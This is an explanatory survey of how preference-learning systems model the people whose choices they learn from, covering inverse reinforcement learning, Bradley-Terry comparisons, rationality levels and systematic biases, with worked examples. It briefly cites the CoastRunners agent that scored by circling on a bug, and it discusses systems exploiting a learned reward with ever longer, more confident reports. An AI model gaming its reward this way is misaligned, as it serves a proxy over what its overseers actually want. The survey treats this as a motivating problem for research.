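# Learning human preferences from people who are noisy, biased or a group

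## What a machine assumes about people when it infers what they want

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from their actions or judgements. Engineers turned to it because hand-written goals often go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent rewarded for its score never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. A hand-written formula for "considerate driving" or "a good report" is even less likely to work, so the designer lets the system learn the goal from a person.

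The overseer is the individual or group whose preferences the system is meant to learn and serve. People don't always do what they want. They make mistakes, forget, put things off, are swayed by a confident tone and disagree with one another. Any method that infers what people want from their behaviour must therefore contain a rule connecting the two, called the human model.

### Rewards, policies and a rug

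Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room with a rug in the middle. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a small grid containing a rug, and the version here uses invented numbers. Each square the robot can stand on is a state, and each move is an action. Because a wheel may slip, a transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. These parts, together with a starting state, a reward function and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, form a Markov decision process, the standard description of a task carried out step by step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

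The reward function assigns a number to each step: −1 for every move, +10 for reaching the far side, and −w for every rug square, where w is how much the overseer minds footprints on the rug. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the expected total reward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, and an optimal policy maximizes this value.

Discounting hardly matters on a trip this short. The straight route takes four moves, two of them onto the rug, and earns 10 − 4 − 2w = 6 − 2w. The detour round the rug takes six moves and earns 4. So the straight route is better if w is below 1, the detour is better if w is above 1, and they tie at 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known w and finds the route by trial and error, whereas preference learning tries to infer w from the fact that the overseer took the detour.

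### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning answers that question from a record of what someone did in each state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". In its Bayesian form the method starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R and multiplies it by the probability, under R, of every action the person took:

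P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The factors P(a | s, R) are the model of the human. Each gives the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in state s. Without them, a machine can't infer what the person wants, however much behavior it observes.

Ng and Russell assume that the person always takes an optimal action. One detour round the rug then shows only that w is at least 1, so values of 1.5 and 50 fit equally well. A reward of zero everywhere fits just as well, because it makes every route optimal, as Martin points out in a university lecture on the method. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it adds no evidence about w.

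Some of the leftover ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice. But the difference between 1.5 and 50 matters in a new room where the way round takes thirty moves. There the robot should cross the rug if the figure is 1.5, but still walk round if it is 50.

Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for learning a reward function instead of having the machine copy the person. Designers prefer a learned reward when the machine must outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable. A reward function is also usually a far more compact description of a task than a policy is.

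### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise when a task is done well but find it hard to demonstrate. Nobody can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move, for example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare examples of behaviour instead, and their method is the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Three processes run at the same time. A policy produces behaviour and trains on an estimate of the reward function. A person watches two clips of the behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, that they are equal, or that she can't compare them. A neural network adjusts the reward estimate to fit the judgements so far. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated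 robot a backflip. Chatbot developers later adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of clips. The people who supply such comparisons or scores are called raters, and they need not be the overseer.

Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that the chance a person prefers a clip rises with the total reward over it, according to a formula for random error that many later systems share. They also assume a 10% chance that the answer is random, because people make errors at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. They add in a footnote that the formula leaves out discounting, which can be interpreted as assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip things happen.

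### Running the human model backwards

Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations and comparisons can both be described as a person choosing from a set of options, where the choice is approximately the one with the highest reward. The options in a comparison are the two clips on the screen, and in a demonstration they are all the paths the person could have walked. Switching a robot off also fits this description, since the person could have left it running.

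The description also shows how much the designer has to assume. Nobody sees all the options a person had when giving a demonstration, and a wrong guess about them can make the inference wrong. The designer also has to interpret feedback, such as a trainer's +1 or −1 for each of a robot's attempts. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished robots relative to what they had expected, so a −1 doesn't necessarily mean the attempt was bad. The trainer may have thought it was decent but hoped for better.

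Armstrong and Mindermann write the general relation as p(R) = π. The planner p is the human model seen as a function: it takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, mistakes included. The learner observes π and wants R. In the words of *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), it finds R "by inverting this model". Put in a different p and the same π gives a different R. (That behaviour alone can't fix both p and R is something Armstrong and Mindermann prove.)

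*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tries to learn p from data as well, and presents the choice as one between assuming the person's behaviour model and learning it. For people whose choices are far from optimal, its guarantee requires training demonstrations produced by the same behaviour model as the ones to be interpreted. The designer no longer has to specify how people err, but must assume that the people in the training set err in the same way as the overseer.

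### The perfect optimiser

Ng and Russell's paper assumes that the person always takes a best action, which is the simplest human model but one that fails easily. Suppose the overseer walks round the rug on ninety-nine days, then walks straight across it on one day while talking on the phone. The detours require w to be at least 1, and the crossing requires it to be at most 1. Only w = 1 is left, which implies that she minds the detour and the footprints exactly equally, despite having avoided the rug ninety-nine times. In the Bayesian formula, the crossing multiplies the probability of every larger w by zero, and no later observation can undo that. If she had instead wandered two squares back and forth before setting off, no value of w would make her behaviour optimal, and the calculation would rule out every value.

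Later methods loosened the assumption that people choose the best option. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, researchers in 2006 added slack to the constraints so that a person could fall somewhat short of the best. They say that from 2008 the field mostly moved to noisy rationality, which accounts for occasional mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often but make random errors.

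Noisy rationality doesn't account for mistakes that a person makes repeatedly. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. An algorithm that observes her keystrokes might infer that resetting passwords is her goal. In another example, a man walks to a café that has already closed. If the algorithm assumes he knew the opening hours, it will infer that he wanted a walk. A single mistake is inconsistent with the rest of the data, but when a mistake is regular, a reward function that treats it as a goal fits well, and more data of the same kind only improves the fit. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that repeated errors distort inference under noisy rationality.

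### Two reports

The rest of the argument uses a smaller example, in which an overseer chooses between two reports on the same subject. Report A is short and accurate, and report B is long and confident. She compares them ten times and picks B seven times. The machine has to infer what she wants from these choices.

If she is a perfect optimiser, she must be indifferent between A and B. Each choice of B means that B is at least as good as A, and each choice of A means the reverse, so both can hold only if the two are equally good. How often she chose each one makes no difference, and a nine-to-one split would have led to the same conclusion. A system that assumes she is a perfect optimiser may therefore write whichever report takes fewer resources to produce.

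If she instead makes random mistakes, the count matters, and choosing B seven times out of ten suggests a mild preference for B. How mild depends on how error-prone the designer assumes she is. The system should write B every time, because she prefers it, even if only slightly.

Or she may favor long reports because they look like hard work, and confident ones because they spare her the effort of checking. This is a systematic bias, a departure from the best choice that runs in a predictable direction and doesn't average out over more trials. She may actually prefer A and have picked it the three times she read closely. If so, the system should write A, even though she chose it less often.

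Perhaps "she" is ten people who share a login, seven of whom like B and three of whom like A. Nobody in the group has a mild preference. The question of whether to serve the majority or give each reader the report that suits them arises only under this interpretation.

All four readings fit the same ten trials. If the indifferent optimiser tends to break ties in favour of B, they also predict about the same split for the next ten.

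### Why a good forecast is not enough

That agreement would be enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine meant to imitate someone needn't infer the person's real preferences, as long as the preferences it infers help it imitate them. It does need the real ones if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

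In an essay on goal inference, Christiano argues that people want machines to make better decisions than human experts do, but a perfectly accurate model of a human leads to mimicry "and no farther". Any improvement must come from the part of the model that identifies which of the person's actions were mistakes, and so what the machine should do differently. He calls this error model "the main affair". He grants that people are close enough to rational in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, for a simple error model to work, but he doubts that this holds for designing a city or running a company.

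A system can also predict people accurately and still be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A system that models the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the first. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a closer look at how she works would reveal the goal, and respond with a precedent from language modelling. There, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, contrary to what linguistic theory suggested. The analogy shows that a cruder model can predict better, but not how often that would happen with human goals.

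The system goes on to optimise what it has learned, so the error can affect reports unlike those it learned from. If it has concluded that the overseer likes B, it can look for reports longer and more confident than any she has judged, and her ten choices provide no check on those. Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard human models, the ambiguity left in the reward function does no harm while the system stays in the environment where it learned, but that the learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer soundly to a new one. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But an overseer with a bias towards length will still favour the longer report in fresh comparisons.

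Anyone who builds or evaluates a system that infers what people want first has to consider how much random error to assume in their choices. They then have to consider systematic errors, which differ according to whether the person is acting on a plan or judging someone else's work, and what justifies calling a choice a mistake. Next, the designer has to ask how many people the signal comes from and how to weigh them. According to the editor's note to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a hand-built model of human bias will be incomplete but will do better than assuming that people choose optimally. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification, a difference between the assumed human model and the way people actually choose, to remain in all but very narrow domains. The designer therefore also has to find out how much damage the remaining error does and what the system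 should do when its human model may be wrong.

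## People who make random mistakes: the standard noise model and its strength

Suppose the overseer does prefer report B, and her three choices of report A were slips. To turn seven choices out of ten into a measure of preference, the designer needs a rule for how often people slip. Noisy rationality provides that rule. Researchers also call it Boltzmann rationality, because the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's distribution over energy states has the same form. Under this rule the probability of choosing an option o is proportional to the exponential of its value:

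P(o) = exp(β × R(o)) / Σ exp(β × R(o′))

R(o) is the reward of option o, the sum runs over every option the person could have chosen, and β is the rationality level. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β rises, the person becomes more likely to choose the best option, and in the limit of infinite β they are a perfect optimiser again.

With only two options, dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives

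P(B rather than A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(B) − R(A))))

which is the logistic function of β times the value gap. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. In this model the logarithm of the odds of choosing B is simply β × gap. Seven choices out of ten are odds of 7 to 3, and the natural logarithm of 7/3 is 0.85. So for the two reports β × gap = 0.85, and the gap itself depends on the β that the designer assumes.

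| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 1 | Gap implied by 7 choices out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 |

Ten choices are weak evidence for any of these gaps, because someone with no preference has about a one-in-six chance of picking B at least seven times.

Under the formula, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, a wrong choice should happen about once in 22,000 tries, so a single misclick on such a pair would make the estimated rewards much less accurate. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer, which keeps the chance of a wrong answer at 5% or more, however large the gap.

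### Where the formula comes from

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to the choice axiom of Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist. Under the axiom, the ratio between the chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on the other options available. If the overseer picks report B over report A at seven to three, that ratio should stay the same when a third report is added. It follows that each option o has a positive desirability v(o), and that the chance of choosing it is its share of the total, v(o) / Σ v(o′).

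Luce's axiom doesn't determine how an option's desirability v depends on its reward R. But if we also assume that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, then the ratio v(B)/v(A) can depend only on the difference R(B) − R(A). Among well-behaved functions, only the exponential has this property, so v = exp(βR), where β is a free constant.

Another route starts from the designer's ignorance. Say she knows how much reward a person's choices earn on average and nothing else. Many probability distributions would produce that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out one, since any other would build in something she doesn't know. Maximizing the entropy −Σ p log p, while holding the average reward fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives the condition

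−log p(o) − 1 + λ + β × R(o) = 0

for every option, where λ and β are the multipliers for the two constraints. Solving for p(o) gives the exponential formula again. Ziebart and colleagues built inverse reinforcement learning on this principle in 2008. Their options were whole paths, and they held fixed the average of each feature of a path, such as the number of rug squares it crosses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Jeon and colleagues with extending the same justification to other kinds of feedback.

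Neither derivation is evidence about people. Luce's axiom is a claim about choice that could be false, and maximum entropy is advice on what to assume when one knows little. The formula does have a testable consequence, which is that log-odds add. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1, so the formula predicts that she picks A over C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test on trained artificial agents choosing between objects. The test fits one score per object to three quarters of the data, then checks whether the scores predict which object in each remaining pair the agent picks more often. This is lenient, because an agent could pass even if the percentages predicted from the scores were far off, as long as they identified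 the object it picks more often.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) points out that a reward model trained on comparisons has the right form if people follow Luce's rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry is still the predominant approach, but that it is unclear what the method recovers from data that violate the model. The formula also doesn't cover raters who answer that they can't compare two clips, as Christiano and colleagues allowed them to do. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rationality model that covers incomparable pairs.

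### What mistakes reveal

A designer would learn less from an overseer who never made mistakes. If she chose B ten times out of ten, the designer would know that B is better, but not by how much. If she makes more mistakes when two reports are close in value, the designer can estimate how close they are from how often she errs. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) gives a formal version of this for agents with unknown utilities. As β goes to infinity, the agents' choices converge on the best response and learning their utilities becomes impossible.

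*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a rule for choosing which rater to ask. The rule uses the current belief about the reward function to calculate how accurate that belief should be after one more answer from each rater, then picks the rater whose answer should make it most accurate.

The most reliable rater isn't always the best choice for estimating the size of a gap between two options. For a rater with a known β, one answer's Fisher information about the gap is β² × P × (1 − P), where P is her chance of picking the better option. This quantity determines how precisely a large number of such answers can estimate the gap. As β grows, β² increases but P × (1 − P) shrinks towards zero. For a gap of 1, the product is 0.20 at β = 1, 0.41 at β = 3 and only 0.005 at β = 10. It peaks near β = 2.4, where she picks the better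 option about 92% of the time.

That calculation assumes the designer already knows roughly how large the gap is. Early on she may not know which option is better, and a reliable rater is the best person to ask about that. In a simulation by Barnett and colleagues, the rule for choosing raters picked those with a high β first and those with a lower β later. The simulation had 21 raters, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. The learner had to find the weight of each feature over 100 questions, and the simulation was repeated with 100 different sets of true weights. The rule beat always asking the most rational rater, picking a rater at random, and always asking a rater with β = 1.

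Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's belief converges on the true reward function when questions are random and every rater's β is positive and finite. They assume that the learner knows each β in advance and that all the raters share one reward function.

The gain from asking a less rational rater also requires that she err more often on close calls. Suppose she instead misclicks 8% of the time whatever is on the screen. A learner that applies the formula would infer that every better option is better by the same amount, 2.4/β, and would be wrong about nearly all of them. Her errors carry no information about value, and the learner cannot detect this from a single pair.

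### Only the product counts

The two reports gave 0.85 for β × gap, and further choices would make that number more precise without separating β from the gap. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) state in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that, in general, multiplying every reward by a number c and dividing every β by c leaves the probability of every answer the same. Adding a constant to all the rewards also leaves these probabilities unchanged.

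For one rater giving one kind of feedback, a wrong β is often harmless. β then works like a unit of measurement, and changing the unit doesn't change which report is best. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β preserves the ordering of policies. The value of β starts to matter when the designer brings in anything with its own scale.

In the simplest case, writing report B takes resources that the designer values at 0.5. The system should write B if β is 1, because B is then better by 0.85, but it should write A if β is 3, because B is then better by only 0.28. The value of β also matters when the designer has a prior. If she expects gaps between reports to stay below about 0.5, she will find the gap of 1.69 implied by β = 0.5 implausible, and the calculation will shrink it towards zero. The gap of 0.28 implied by β = 3 already fits her expectations.

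When there are several raters, β also determines how much each rater's answers count. Suppose the designer is choosing between two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, and starts with even odds. Each answer from a rater with level β multiplies the odds by exp(β) in favour of the report she picked. If a careful rater with β = 3 picks A once and a careless rater with β = 0.5 picks B four times, the exponents add up to 3 for A and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for B, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that A is better. If the designer had assumed β = 1 for both raters, the totals would have been 1 for A and 4 for B, and the same answers would have given odds of about 20 to 1 that B is better.

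### Choosing a value for β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb for all kinds of feedback. The meaning of a β of 1 depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it describes a person who gets even the clearest comparison wrong 27% of the time, but if they run from 0 to 100, it describes someone who almost never errs except on close calls.

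Ghosal and colleagues compared the default β of 1 with a β fitted to the person. To fit it, they gave a simulated person a reward function that the learner already knew, collected her answers to questions, and chose the β that made those answers most probable. This took 20 answers, five for each of four known reward functions. The learner then inferred an unknown reward function from five more answers. The tasks were small grids in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares, and the learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much less regret than the default and did about as well as the true β.

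They also found that guessing β too high does more harm than guessing it too low, which only makes the learner slower to reach a conclusion. In the example with two hypotheses about the reports, suppose A is really better by 1 and the overseer picks B by mistake. A learner that assumes β = 1 moves to odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong report, while one that assumes β = 10 moves to 22,000 to 1. In general, the probability that the formula assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises.

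Ghosal and colleagues also argue that, for a person who never errs, the true reward function remains a best-fitting one at any assumed β. Their proof compares only the numerators of the formula, but the denominator also depends on the reward function. A reward function that exaggerates the differences in reward will generally fit a correct choice better than the true one does. The advice to err toward a low β is therefore better supported by their simulations and by the effect of mistakes than by this result.

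The same person can need a different β for each kind of feedback. For example, she may find it hard to steer a robot through a demonstration but easy to compare two finished paths. Ghosal and colleagues found that, even at equal β, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were highly rational, but less informative when people were noisy. Most of the paths a demonstrator could take may reveal little about the reward, so a noisy demonstrator often takes an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can leave those paths out.

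This matters for a robot that chooses what to ask. In one simulation the person had β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, in which she chose when to halt the robot. When the robot used a default β of 1 for all three, it overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons. Correcting the β it used to choose its questions greatly changed the reward function it learned.

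A study with seven people gave similar results. Each person used slippery controls to give five demonstrations, and also answered five comparisons, for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, and helped even more when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The sample was small, and the experimenters had deliberately made the grid-world demonstrations hard.

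Calibration requires giving someone a reward function to act on. Ghosal and colleagues concede that this may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators. A rater can follow an instruction to prefer the report with fewer spelling mistakes, but her β on that task is a poor guide to her β when she judges which report is more accurate.

*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) avoids calibration by comparing raters with one another. If two raters have the same values, their log-odds are β₁ × gap and β₂ × gap, and dividing one by the other cancels the gap. If a colleague of the overseer picks report B nine times out of ten, her log-odds are 2.2 against the overseer's 0.85, so her β is about 2.6 times as high. This method gives the ratio of the two βs but not their overall scale, and the ratio is enough to weigh the raters' answers against each other.

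This conclusion depends on the assumption that the two raters share the same values. The colleague may be no more careful than the overseer and simply like B more, which would give identical numbers on one pair of reports. Many pairs would help to separate the two explanations. If the raters differ only in β, the colleague's log-odds should be 2.6 times the overseer's on every pair, but this won't hold if she has different tastes.

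Shejole and colleagues estimate the rewards and every rater's β together. They tested this on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 raters about which of two faces was older, which could be checked against real ages. Plain Bradley-Terry put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and their method 79.21%. The people who built the dataset had already removed raters who failed easy test questions, which may explain the small gain. Replacing the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution made hardly any difference (79.17%). On a smaller set of 11,763 judgements about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%, but an older method that assumes each rater has some chance of judging by the reversed ranking reached 70.02%.

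The advantage grew with the addition of simulated raters who answered at random, always picked the same side of the screen or deliberately gave the wrong answer. When these made up as many as 44.4% of the raters, the ranking from plain Bradley-Terry got substantially worse, while methods with a separate β per rater held up best. In further simulations, the estimates were less accurate when each rater gave only a few answers, because each β is one more number to learn.

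Shejole and colleagues let β go below zero to represent raters who answer backwards. This creates another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The designer can't tell from the choices alone whether most raters are honest or most answer backwards, and so has to assume that most are honest.

### Options that resemble one another

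Luce's axiom gives odd results when two options are nearly the same. In the standard example, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so he drives half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under the axiom, the ratio of car to red bus stays at one to one, and the blue bus is as good as the red, so he would choose each option a third of the time. In practice, he would presumably still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses.

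Duplicate options also distort inference, which works backward from choices to preferences. Suppose the overseer receives a third report, C, which is report B with a new title page. She still picks A 30% of the time and divides the remaining 70% equally between B and C. The ratio of B choices to A choices is now 35 to 30, and its logarithm is 0.15. Her estimated preference for B over A has therefore fallen from 0.85 to 0.15, in units of 1/β, even though her actual preferences haven't changed.

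Bobu and colleagues tested whether adding similar options shifts people's choices as much as the noise model predicts. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and showed each of the rest a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose mainly between a path to the left and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The noise model predicts that only 23% of this second group would go left, but 41% did.

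Their alternative, which they call LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (total similarity of the path to all paths)

Under LESS, three near-copies share the weight of one path, so the prediction for the left path stays at 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the noise model's prediction but not from LESS's. But the second group had only 37 people, so the result is much clearer evidence against the noise model than for LESS.

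The difference matters most for demonstrations, because any path through a room has many near-copies. Bobu and colleagues show that the noise model learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. In simulations, each model recovered the reward function better when the simulated person followed that model. The researchers then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because a computer can consider only a sample of the paths the arm could have taken, they checked whether different samples led to the same inferred reward.

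In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the noise model with a single demonstration and with small samples, but less consistent with all 12 demonstrations pooled. These results don't show which model was more accurate, because the demonstrations came from real people and nobody knew the true reward function. LESS also needs the designer to specify which features make two paths similar.

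A designer who asks people only to compare two reports at a time largely avoids the problem of duplicates, since there is no third option to take a share of the choices. The formula still assumes that each report has a value to the person that stays the same in every comparison. Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, cite studies in which people's preferences shifted systematically with the set of options on offer. They propose treating desirability as a comparison among the options present, not as a fixed number for each. If that is right, the value learned from one set of pairs may not hold for another.

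### Errors that repeat

The noise model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, but people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the model is already given that she wants to get there quickly, it still predicts route B for the fifth day. The four days don't change its prediction, because under the formula her next choice depends only on the situation and the reward function, not on her earlier choices.

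Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead of single choices or paths, so that P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π). A person draws one policy and keeps to it. Each action she takes is evidence about which policy she drew, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A again.

They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a computer game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The noise model did no better than random guessing at predicting the players' next moves in any of three kitchens. The version with policies did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate people in a separate set of games, though it had to adapt to each player within a session of less than three minutes. When used to model the partner, it also produced better teammates for a simulated human player than the noise model did.

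In all these experiments the learner knew the reward function, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. They argue that if the noise model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That claim seems too strong, because Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with biases that the noise model doesn't contain and found that a fitted β still improved the inferred reward in some cases.

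Repeated errors make the learner too confident. In the walker example, suppose the learner knows that one route is better for her by 1, but not whether it is A or B. With β = 1, four days on route A give odds of 55 to 1 in favour of A. If she chose on the first day and has followed habit since, the four days are only as informative as one, and the odds should be 2.7 to 1. The designer could get those odds by lowering β to 0.25, but the model would then give her only a 56% chance of taking the better route on any given day, when she in fact takes the same route every day. No single β gives both the right confidence and the right forecast, because β controls how often she errs but not whether her errors are correlated.

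### One number for a whole person

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue more broadly that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can give good demonstrations where a novice can't, a doctor may check a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's attention may fade over a long session. The paper sets out research questions but reports no experiments and offers no replacement formula. They acknowledge that the field uses simple models mainly to keep learning tractable.

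Letting β vary answers part of this complaint within the noise model. Yamagata et al. and Shejole et al. give each rater a separate β, and Ghosal et al. give each kind of feedback its own. A designer can also set β for each comparison, lowering it where she suspects a bias. Researchers in this area have studied change over time less. Barnett et al. hold each rater's β constant, and suggest that future work let it vary between situations to capture what each rater is expert in.

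A better β can limit the harm from systematic errors, though it can't make them random. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, judged an experience by its most intense moment, or thought good outcomes likelier than they were. For the first two groups, a fitted β generally led to less regret than the default of 1, though often to much more than a correct model of the bias. For the optimists, it made no improvement.

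To investigate the difference, they fitted β separately for many reward functions. The best β for short-sighted people was similar each time, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks also worked on the new task. The best β for optimists varied widely. Strongly optimistic behaviour also didn't resemble noisy rationality at any β, under any of the reward functions they tried.

A close fit didn't guarantee success either. When the simulated person cared about almost nothing beyond the next step, the noise model matched her behaviour very well, but it did so about equally well for every reward function in the sample. The learner therefore couldn't identify hers, and a designer who checked only the fit would not have noticed the problem.

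## People who plan badly: systematic errors in behaviour

No single rationality level worked across tasks for the optimists that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, because optimists err in one direction. A designer who knows the direction can write the error into the human model instead of treating it as noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this by changing one term at a time in the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

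V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The value of state s, V(s), is the most reward a person can expect from there on. For each action a, the planner takes every state s′ that might follow and adds the reward for reaching it to its discounted value. It averages these sums, weighted by the transition probabilities P, and keeps the action with the highest average. Since V appears on both sides of the formula, the planner starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere, and reapplies the formula until the values settle.

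A perfect optimiser does this with the true probabilities and rewards. Noisy rationality changes the "max", so that the best action is the most likely choice, not a certain one. The systematic biases change the other terms.

The designer can model myopia by lowering the discount factor γ, or by applying the formula only h times so that the modelled person ignores everything more than h steps ahead.

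Hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, replaces the square bracket with

[r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)] / [1 + k × V(s′)]

where a larger k means a stronger preference for rewards now. If a reward R lies d further steps away, repeated use of this formula makes it worth R / (1 + k × d × R).

A person under the illusion of control overrates her influence on chance events. Chan and colleagues model this by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a step on ice goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips otherwise. At n = 2, she plans as if the step succeeds 94% of the time. When n is below 1, she underrates her influence, and at n = 0.1 she plans as if the step succeeds only 53% of the time.

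Optimism also distorts the probabilities, but the distortion depends on how good each outcome is. Chan and colleagues multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × [r + γV]), where r + γV is the outcome's value, and rescale the results to sum to 1. With ω = 1, a person facing even odds between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0 believes she has a 73% chance of the better one. A negative ω represents pessimism.

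A loss-averse person gives losses more weight than equal gains. A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of r counts as −c × log(1 + r), where c is the weight on losses. Suppose she is offered a coin toss that wins 20 or loses 10, for an average gain of 5. At c = 1 she accepts, because the gain counts as 3.04 and the loss as −2.40. At c = 2 the loss counts as −4.80 and she refuses. A machine that ignored her loss aversion would infer from her refusal that she disliked coin tosses or cared little about the prize.

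### A near reward and a far one

Suppose a person can take a reward of 4 one step away or walk on to a different reward five steps away. The machine has to infer x, the value of the far reward to her. She takes the 4. If she discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, the near reward was worth 4γ to her and the far one xγ⁵, so x must be below 4/γ⁴. That limit is about 4.9 if γ is 0.95 and about 16.7 if γ is 0.7. If she looks only four steps ahead, her choice puts no limit on x, because she would have taken the 4 whatever the far reward was worth.

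Suppose x is really 10 and her γ is 0.7. A machine that assumes 0.95 concludes that x is below 4.9. If it later chooses for her when both rewards are one step away, it will probably give her the 4, although she would rather have the 10.

The opposite error also does harm. Suppose she is patient, with γ = 0.95, and the machine assumes 0.7. It learns only that x is below 16.7, and if it began by treating every value from 0 to 20 as equally likely, its average estimate is now 8.3. With both rewards one step away it picks the far one's kind, though her choice showed that this is worth less than 4.9 to her and quite possibly less than 4. (General bounds on the damage from a wrong discount factor come later.)

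### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues used simulated people to measure how much such errors matter. Real volunteers have a mixture of biases, and an experimenter can't choose which bias a volunteer has. Nobody knows a volunteer's true reward function either, and asking her helps only if the same biases don't distort her answers.

Their first experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. The reward depended on three numbers with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the same model that generated the simulated person's behaviour. Its score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

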